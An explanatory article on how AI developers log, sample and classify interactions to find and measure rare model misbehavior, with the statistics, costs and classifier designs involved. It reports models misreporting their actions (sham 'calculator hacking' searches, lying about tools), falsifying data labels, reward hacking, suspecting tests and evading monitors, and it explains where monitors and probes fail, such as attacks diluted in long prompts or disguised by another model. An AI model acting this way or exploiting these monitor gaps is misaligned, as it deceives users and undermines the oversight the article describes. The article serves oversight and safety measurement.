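# Deciding which rare AI model behaviors to log and keep

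## Why can a developer not keep and read everything?

A company that runs a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can store a log of its use. The log may include what people and programs send to the model, what the model returns and, when the model works as an agent, the commands it runs and their results. Developers use these logs to find misuse, reconstruct incidents and estimate how often a model misbehaves. Each entry is an *interaction*, which the developer may define as a single request with its response, a conversation, or an agent's whole run from task to result.

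The behaviors that matter most for safety are often very rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes how training and guardrails make undesirable responses improbable but still possible. Testing before release mostly misses these responses. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), estimating the chance of a one-in-100,000 response by plain sampling takes on the order of a million samples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that a model receives far more calls after release, on more varied inputs, so a behavior that no test found can still occur. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and Liu and colleagues cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT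 messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior happens about 2,500 times a day, and no team could read the whole log to find it.

### Four decisions

People use "logging" and "monitoring" loosely for four decisions that a developer can make separately.

The developer decides which interactions to record in storage. Under a zero data retention agreement, for example, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, apart from stated exceptions. The developer also decides which interactions to flag. A *trigger*, which is an automatic rule or a classifier, marks an interaction as possibly relevant to safety, but the flag is only a suspicion until someone confirms it. The system normally deletes records after a set period, called the *retention window*, and the developer chooses which ones to keep longer. Finally, the developer decides which records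 a person or a strong model should read.

Flagging a conversation, storing it, and having a model or a person read it are separate steps, and any of them can happen without the others. A trigger can fire on text that the provider never stores, leaving only a count. A flagged record can sit unopened until its deletion date. A model can process a conversation that no employee ever sees, as in Clio, an Anthropic system that summarizes conversations, groups the summaries and shows analysts descriptions of the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that only a small number of authorized staff can open the individual records. A company that "monitors all its traffic" may therefore only be running a cheap classifier over it.

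A developer can flag and read records later, as long as the records exist. A developer who builds a better trigger next month can run it over everything still in storage. If the system never made a record or has deleted it, replaying the request is a poor substitute, even if the request was saved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried something similar at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write another. One misbehavior they measured was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, compared with 35.2 in actual use. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the replay set-up and the live system. Replay is even harder for agents, because one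 run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository and network responses that nobody can reproduce.

### What a billion interactions a day would cost

Suppose a developer handles one billion interactions a day, each a request and response totaling about 10 kilobytes of text. These numbers are illustrative, but ChatGPT's reported daily volume is higher.

Storing the text takes 10 terabytes a day. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, a day's traffic costs about $200 a month to store, and a year's traffic costs about $73,000 a month, which a large developer can easily afford.

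Having a model grade a billion interactions a day would cost $1 million a day at a tenth of a cent each. That price is realistic for a quick reading by a cheap model. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running 100,000 conversations through Clio would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per conversation. A 10-kilobyte exchange is roughly two and a half times as long, so it would cost close to a tenth of a cent at the same 2024 prices. Per-token prices vary by roughly a factor of ten across model tiers, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), so using a more capable model could raise the cost toward $10 million a day.

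People cannot read every interaction at this scale. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), in a cost model for checking customer-service replies, assumes 30 seconds per item at $50 an hour, or $0.42 per item. At that rate, reading a billion interactions a day would cost $420 million a day and require about a million people working eight-hour shifts. Thirty seconds is also not long to judge whether a model has deceived someone.

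Agent runs are far longer than chats. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. Sessions averaged 101 tool calls (an agent's requests to run a command, open a file and so on), but the median was 25, and one session in a hundred had more than about 1,400. These were the researchers' own working sessions, so the exact figures may not apply to other users, but other users probably also have a few very long sessions.

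Even so, storing text is cheap if the developer saves only what is new at each step. The agent's model receives the entire history again at every step, about 119,000 tokens at the median, compared with 875 new ones. Saving the full input each time would make the log more than twenty times as large as saving only the additions. The additions and the model's output average about 600,000 tokens per session, or a little over 2 megabytes at four bytes a token. Storing that for a year at the assumed price costs less than a tenth of a cent, while the average session cost $9.70 to run at list prices. Images, attachments and copies of the files an agent changed would take more room.

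The expensive part is reading the logs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* shows that if a monitor checks an agent after every message and rereads the whole history each time, the amount of text it processes grows with the square of the run's length. For a run of 100 equally long messages, the monitor processes 5,050 messages' worth of text instead of 100. For a run of 1,000, it processes about 500,000. Using a smaller model to save money works in some settings but not others. In one of the benchmark's test settings, the monitors that avoided this quadratic growth kept an AUC of at least 0.90 with models as small as 2 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen harmless one. In another setting, the best of these monitors fell from 0.98 to 0.81 when a 2-billion-parameter model replaced one with 27 billion.

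Privacy and the strain on reviewers also limit how much a developer can keep and read. When Anthropic ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 raw Claude conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. If the 10% figure held for the illustrative billion interactions a day, a developer with a 30-day retention window would hold 3 billion interactions with identifying content at any moment. All of them would be exposed if an intruder copied the store. Cutting the window to a week would reduce that to 700 million, but the developer would have about three weeks less to notice that something had gone wrong. Tamkin and colleagues also mention the strain on reviewers, who face repetitive work and sometimes distressing material.

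Confidentiality also limits what a developer's own researchers can study. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allowed such use of their data. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, programs calling the model directly and the coding agent Codex, so their results could not have included rare behavior from those sources. For text, then, review capacity, the duty of confidentiality and the damage a breach would do are much tighter limits than disk space.

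### The basic measures

Since nobody can read everything, a developer relies on triggers and samples, and needs terms to describe how well they work. The examples in the table all use the same invented day, with one billion interactions, 1,000 of which show the behavior in question. The trigger catches 900 of those 1,000 and also flags one in every thousand harmless interactions.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
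|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The true share of interactions that show the behavior | 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million |
| Recall | The share of true events that the trigger catches | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless interactions that the trigger flags | About 1 million in a billion, or 0.1% |
| Precision | The share of flagged interactions that are true events | 900 of about 1 million, or 0.09% |
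| Inclusion probability | The known chance that the logging rules kept a given interaction | 1 if the rules keep every flagged interaction; 1 in 10,000 if a random draw kept it |

The trigger in this example has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, yet more than 99.9% of what it flags is harmless. This is because there are a million harmless interactions for every bad one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The trigger cuts the reading a thousandfold, but reviewing the remaining million interactions at 30 seconds each would still occupy about 1,000 people full time and cost some $420,000 a day, or over $450 for each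 true event found.

A prevalence figure is of little use without its unit, such as messages or users. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. Confusing the two rates would produce a sevenfold error.

A conversation's inclusion probability also depends on whether the sampler draws whole conversations or individual model responses. Anthropic used both methods for Clio. Drawing conversations gives each one the same chance, while drawing responses and then including the conversation around each favors long conversations. At low sampling rates, a conversation with twenty responses is about twenty times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single response. An analyst who knows these chances can correct for them afterwards, but one who assumes they are equal will overstate any behavior that tends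 to appear late in long conversations.

### Finding cases and measuring rates

A developer keeps logs for two purposes that need different samples. The first is to find particular interactions in order to stop an attack, investigate an incident or fix a fault in the model. This requires a set small enough to read that contains as many true events as possible, even if it looks nothing like ordinary traffic. The second is to measure how common a behavior is, whether it is growing, and whether a new model is worse than the last. This requires a sample that represents the traffic, or at least a known probability of inclusion for every interaction.

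In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a selection rule suited to finding cases of misconduct. Models searched past conversations for points where the user's mood soured, then examined those conversations for misconduct. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. However, they would give a misleading estimate of how often the model breaks the rules, because they overrepresent violations that annoy users and underrepresent those that leave users content, probably including flattery.

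Williams and colleagues tested both kinds of collection by forecasting whether particular kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. One forecast used a uniform sample of real traffic, and the other used prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had caused failures before. Among the kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the uniform sample gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and the hand-picked prompts in 7 of 13, which is about chance. Thirteen cases are not many, and overall the uniform sample did no better than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the rates barely moved. The hand-picked prompts also came from real users, so artificial wording cannot explain their poor forecasts, and the more likely cause is that they were selected for difficulty.

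A uniform sample does no better at finding rare cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the lower limit of its method as about one in 200,000 messages and says that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. On the invented day in the table, a random draw of one interaction in 10,000 would keep 100,000 records and catch, on average, a tenth of one true event. The developer would wait about ten days for one case, while the trigger catches 900 every day. But the developer could not tell from the flagged records whether the 900 confirmed cases came from 1,000 events that day or 10,000.

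## How large must a random sample be to show a rare behavior?

To learn how common a behavior is, a developer needs a *baseline sample*, which is a set of interactions that the logging system keeps at random, whether or not a trigger fires. The right size depends on how rare the behavior is and whether the developer wants to see it once or measure its rate.

### Seeing a behavior at least once

If a behavior has prevalence p, a randomly drawn interaction lacks it with probability 1 − p. In a sample of n independent draws, all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula as a stopping rule for tests. The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator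 is about −p, so the developer needs roughly 3/p interactions. This approximation works even for fairly common behaviors. At a prevalence of 1%, it gives 300 interactions, and the exact formula gives 299.

A random sample needs about 100,000 interactions to show a behavior with a prevalence of 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same prevalence for a sample of that size. A behavior that occurs once in 10 million interactions requires a sample of 30 million. A sample of one million would have only a 9.5% chance of containing it.

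On the illustrative service with a billion interactions a day, randomly sampling one in 10,000 would take 300 days to collect 30 million records. By then, the one-in-10-million behavior would have happened about 30,000 times. Sampling 3% of the traffic instead would collect enough records in a day. At the prices assumed earlier, a cheap model could grade all 30 million for $30,000, while human readers would cost $12.6 million. If the grader catches only half the cases, the developer needs twice the sample.

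### Measuring a rate

A sample that contains only one event gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. When events are rare and independent, a count that averages k varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k. To get a standard error of 10%, the developer needs about 100 events, or about 100/p interactions if the behavior occurs at rate p. The estimate will then fall within 10% of the true rate in about two samples out of three. Getting within 10% in 95% of samples takes nearly 400 events.

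| Prevalence | Sample for a 95% chance of one event | Sample for about 100 events | Chance of an event in a sample of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | Over 99.9% |
| 0.003% (about 1 in 33,000) | 100,000 | 3.3 million | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 million | 99.3% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 9.5% |

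With smaller counts, the uncertainty is wide and lopsided. One event in 100,000 interactions gives an estimate of 0.001%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.000025% to 0.0056%, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower. With ten events, the interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it.

### What a sample with no events can prove

If a sample of n interactions contains no event, the best estimate of the rate is zero, which is too confident. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the ordinary bootstrap and Student methods, used in some standard software, both give an interval from zero to zero on such a sample. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same concern in emergency medicine, where researchers recommended exact intervals and a shortcut known as the rule of three.

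The rule of three rearranges the 3/p formula to solve for the rate. A random sample of n would miss a behavior with a prevalence of 3/n only 5% of the time, so finding no examples puts a 95% upper limit of 3/n on the rate. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a collection match a query, uses the 90% version, 2.303/n. The service's interface can then show "fewer than" some number instead of zero.

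OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed 54,218 of the company's employees' past coding-agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn, and a monitor scored misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means that the action looks like part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at severity 3, and flagged neither at severity 4.

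The sample is big enough to compare the two models at severity 3. If their true rates were equal and the flags independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand samples. For severity 4, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 tasks. If a developer ran a million such tasks a day and 55 of them drew severity-4 flags, a sample of this size would still contain none of those flags one time in twenty. The limit applies only to what the monitor would flag. The same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

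A sample with no cases of a behavior can be informative when there is a higher rate to compare it with. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The upper limit on the rate with that prompt is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the original 0.17%, so the explanation almost certainly lowered the rate. Apollo gave the low rates little weight as evidence of good alignment because Astra often wrote that it suspected a test.

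### Why a million turns can be worth fifty thousand

All of these formulas assume independent draws. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how that assumption can fail. Suppose an agent must pass two steps to complete a dangerous task, and passes each with probability 1% in tests. If the steps are independent, it completes the task once in 10,000 tries. If one hidden condition makes both steps succeed or fail together, it completes the task once in 100 tries. Separate tests of each step would give the same results in both cases.

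A conversation can also have a hidden condition, such as a tool that returns faulty results or a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. Once the condition is present, the model is likely to show the behavior in many turns.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. Suppose each conversation has m turns, each turn's outcome has variance v, and any two outcomes in the same conversation have correlation ρ. The number of bad turns in a conversation then has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, compared with mv if the turns were independent. The ratio of these variances, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the total number of turns in the sample by the design effect gives the size of an equally precise sample of independent turns.

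Consider a sample of a million turns, made up of 50,000 conversations of 20 turns each. If the correlation between turns in the same conversation is 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 345,000 independent turns. If the correlation is 1, so that either all of a conversation's turns are bad or none are, it is equivalent to 50,000. At a prevalence of 0.003%, the sample contains 30 bad turns on average in either case. But with a correlation of 1, those turns come from an average of only 1.5 conversations, and 22% of such samples would contain no bad turns.

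The same problem arises between conversations, since 500 flagged conversations can come from one person trying the same attack from a single account. The sampling period matters too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one OpenAI model than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) complicate the comparison. A huge sample from one afternoon may therefore give a precise rate that isn't typical of other times.

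Sampling one random turn from each conversation avoids treating related turns as independent, but a reviewer usually needs the rest of the conversation to judge that turn. Sampling every turn independently is worse, because at a rate of 1%, the chance of keeping all of a twenty-turn conversation is one in 10⁴⁰.

A common solution is to hash the conversation identifier. A hash function turns any identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The logging system scales this number to between 0 and 1 and, for a 1% sample, keeps the turn if the number is below 0.01. Every turn in a conversation has the same identifier, so the system keeps the whole conversation or none of it. This holds even if different servers handle the turns or one arrives a week late, and the servers don't need to communicate. Raising the rate to 2% keeps every conversation that the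 1% rule would have kept and adds more.

The developer should mix a secret key into the hash so that nobody can predict which conversations the system will keep. Changing the key periodically selects a new set. For agents, the whole run should share one identifier, which any helper agents it starts should inherit, or the log will contain fragments of runs. Hashing the account identifier instead would keep or drop all of a person's conversations together. This can reveal misuse spread over many short chats, but it leaves fewer independent units in the sample and builds a much more intrusive record of each person in it.

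The developer should then count conversations or accounts when working out what they can conclude from the sample. If 0.003% of conversations show the behavior, a hashed sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, however many turns the conversations contain.

### OpenAI's deployment-simulation study

Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations to forecast a new model's misbehavior. They sampled user turns uniformly, kept each conversation up to the sampled turn and discarded what followed. They used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March 2026, for a total of about 1.3 million.

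GPT-5 graded each response, real or replayed, for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned content, such as hate, or harmful treatment of users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. After each release, the researchers compared the forecast with the rate in live traffic. They publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then revised them after improving the replay set-up. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after the revision.

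They also registered a prediction that no new kind of misconduct, outside the 20 categories, would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at or above about 0.003%. The researchers assumed that their automated audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new behaviors, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In a sample of 700,000, that requires an average of 20 appearances, or a prevalence of 0.00286%. This threshold matches the 3/p figure for a sample of 100,000 only by coincidence.

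The 3/p rule would have given a limit of about 0.0004% for the same sample. The stricter standard gives a limit nearly seven times higher, but it is more realistic for an open-ended search because one odd response among 700,000 is easy to dismiss. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new behavior. Even if the audit's assumptions hold, a behavior just below the 0.00286% limit could still appear in about 70,000 of ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion messages a day.

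The forecasts for the 20 known categories were often close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The table gives a selection for GPT-5.4, in events per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
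| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which anyone relying on the previous model's rate would have missed. For calculator hacking, in which the model runs sham searches, the forecast was off by a factor of 21 and predicted a change in the wrong direction.

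Sample size cannot explain that error. At 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain nearly 250 cases, for a standard error of about 6%. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

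The choice of conversations matters too. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the live rates, which is surprisingly good for chats that old. Errors were far larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents and tools, both scarce in WildChat.

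Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that a random sample can reveal a behavior nobody was looking for. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI learned of it only after release. Williams and colleagues later ran their open-ended audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, searching the replayed responses for any new kind of misconduct, without a category for calculator hacking. They report that the audit would have found the behavior before release. They call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behavior they already knew about. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was also the highest of any misaligned behavior in the study, which made it an especially easy one for the audit to find.

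The researchers make no such claim for one-in-10-million failures, which is consistent with the 9.5% in the first table. They suggest oversampling the conversations where misconduct is more likely and correcting for this afterwards. They add that even this would not help if a new model can do things that no old conversation would prompt it to do.

### Estimating rare outputs in the laboratory

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure some rare outputs without an enormous sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer, as in an ordinary test, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each.

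Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They drew answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an event. The average weight across all the answers drawn, with harmless ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of how often the real model gives harmful answers.

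The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 direct draws would have only about a 5% chance of including an event that rare.

Reweighting reduces the number of samples needed only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the real one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that it worked well on short pieces of code that could go wrong in only one way. On longer functions that could go wrong in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off because the unsafe model did not always reproduce every kind of failure. Their alternative reverses the change that safety training made to the model, which makes failures common, and then extrapolates back to the real model's rate. With up to about 1,000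 graded answers, it estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct measurements.

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model. Their method pauses partly written answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the answers' statistical weights so that the total probability stays the same.

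All three methods estimate how often a model gives a certain kind of answer to a given prompt. The prevalence in actual use also depends on what people ask. It is the sum, over all prompts, of each prompt's share of traffic times the chance that the model answers it badly. Researchers can estimate that chance in the laboratory, but they can get the traffic shares only from usage records.

This limitation is serious because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of harmful output. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of harmful output was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Testing only the original would have understated the risk from the worst rewording by a factor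 of about 200,000. To estimate prevalence, the developer would also need to know how often users ask each version.

They also showed that estimates for one set of reworded requests could predict the worst case in another set. Both sets came from the same pool, but a developer would need prompts that represent real use. Angell and colleagues describe this as valuable future work. A developer could, for example, take prompts from a baseline sample and estimate the chance of a bad answer to each. This would catch failures that are rare because the model seldom gives the bad answer. But if a failure is rare because hardly anyone sends the prompt that causes it, the developer would still need about 3/p prompts to have a good chance of including one.

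## How do classifiers decide which interactions to keep?

A trigger is a classifier that scores each interaction and acts if the score is above a threshold. Depending on the developer's rules, it may block the response, save the interaction, alert a person or pass the interaction to a more accurate classifier. A trigger can find cases in a day that a random sample would take months to collect.

### What a trigger can measure

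Most obviously, a classifier can read the text of the user's request, the model's response or both together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system that used one classifier for requests and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some harmful responses look innocent unless the classifier also sees the request. The newer system therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the response in context while the model is still writing it. Testers trying to extract help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two weaknesses found, the difference could easily be chance. The exchange classifier also took 50% more computation to run.

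An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

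The developer then has to combine the token scores into one score for the interaction, which is difficult when the text is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They hid some of the requests in prompts padded with whole code repositories. A probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of these requests, because the harmless code lowered the average. One that relied on its highest-scoring tokens missed none, but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the requests in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

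Probes can target the model's own misconduct as well as the user's. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on a task. But using a probe requires access to the model's activations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built at Microsoft that need only the response text. They check for eight behaviors that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships.

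For agents, the trigger can also be a simple rule about tool calls, such as flagging every run that deletes a database. The rule takes little compute and reliably detects the deletion, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the database deleted.

User reports and complaints need no classifier, but they miss whatever users don't notice or don't mind. OpenAI searched for misconduct by looking for a souring mood, which can reveal some problems that users apparently missed. But this signal only doubles the chance of finding a violation, so it is a weak trigger on its own.

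The strength of a trigger depends on its recall divided by its false-positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that an interaction is a true event by this ratio. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 900, so a flag raises the chance of a true event from one in a million to about 900 in a million, the 0.09% precision worked out earlier.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more true events but also produces more false alarms. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the developer could set the threshold at the cost of reading an interaction divided by the value of catching a true event. At the earlier estimate of $0.42 per human review, a developer who would pay $42,000 to catch an event would set the threshold at one in 100,000.

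Most classifier scores aren't accurate probabilities, so developers usually set the threshold by measuring errors on test data. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. Because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in a million were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 100,000 false alarms.

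They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which are hard to distinguish from attacks. The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
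| Harmless cybersecurity conversations of several turns | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A classifier's false-positive rate therefore depends on who is using the service. The probe would flag harmless prompts from security students about ten times as often as those from ordinary programmers, so its overall rate would change with the mix of customers. Its recall also varies with the type of attack. A developer who tested it only on short, undisguised attacks would expect it to catch 91% of attacks, but it might catch little more than half of the disguised ones.

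The best threshold also depends on what happens when a score crosses it. Blocking a harmless response annoys a user, and reading a harmless conversation wastes a reviewer's time and intrudes on someone's privacy. Storing a harmless conversation costs little but carries a privacy risk. A developer can use the same score for all three decisions, with a low threshold for saving, a higher one for human review and the highest for blocking.

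### Why a second classifier may not remove the false alarms

In the invented example of a day with a billion interactions and 1,000 true events, the trigger flags 900 of the events, along with about a million false alarms. Suppose the developer runs everything flagged through a second classifier that also has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the two classifiers err independently, 810 events and about 1,000 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 0.09% to 45%, and one person could read the 1,810 interactions in about 15 hours. A third classifier with the same rates and independent errors would leave 729 events and about one false alarm.

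Real classifiers rarely do this well, because they often wrongly flag the same harmless text. For any classifier, a crime novel with a poisoning scene resembles a request for help with poisoning. Classifiers may also make the same mistakes because they share training data, labels or an underlying model.

Suppose that 5% of the first classifier's false alarms are confusing cases of this kind, and that the second classifier flags them all. About 50,000 false alarms then remain instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 45% to 1.6%. The second classifier could still have a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary traffic, because the 50,000 confusing cases make up only 0.005% of the day's interactions. The developer has to test the second classifier on interactions the first has flagged to find out how well it will work as a second stage.

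Anthropic's published figures suggest that small and large classifiers select much of the same traffic. Its exchange classifier, working alone, flagged 0.038% of real traffic. A later system used a smaller classifier to select about 10% of traffic for a larger one to check. If the two classifiers' decisions were independent, and the larger one was about as strict as the original exchange classifier, the system would have flagged about 0.004% of traffic. It actually flagged 0.036%, nine times as much. The comparison is rough, since the larger classifier used a newer model and some of the flags may have been correct. Still, the likeliest explanation for the gap is that the smaller classifier selects nearly everything the larger one would flag.

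This overlap is useful if the aim is to save money, because the cheap classifier discards interactions that the expensive one would have discarded anyway, so the results hardly change. It is a problem only if the developer is relying on the expensive classifier to remove the cheap one's false alarms.

Using two classifiers in sequence also loses fewer events when both miss the same ones. Akpinar and colleagues set a lightweight classifier to catch at least 90% of true cases, then passed what it flagged to a language model acting as a judge. The judge alone had 78% recall. If the two classifiers' errors had been independent, their combined recall would have been about 70%, but it was 76% on the test set. These figures are averages over eight behaviors, so the calculation is approximate, but the lightweight classifier seems to have lost very few of the cases that the judge would have caught.

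The developer can make errors more independent by combining classifiers that use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information. The scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. This is good evidence that the two miss different attacks. But the comparison used only attacks, so it doesn't show whether they also raise different false alarms on harmless traffic.

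### Cascades in practice

A *cascade* runs a cheap classifier on every interaction and a more expensive one only on those the first selects. In the earlier of Anthropic's two systems, the small classifier cost about a third as much per interaction as the large one, which handled 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's cost per interaction is 1, the cascade's average cost was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that, so making the large one more efficient would have saved little.

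Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe. The probe takes almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the system averages about 5.5% of the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything, an eighth of what it used before. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The complete system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the original exchange classifier, though part of that reduction comes from newer models and better engineering.

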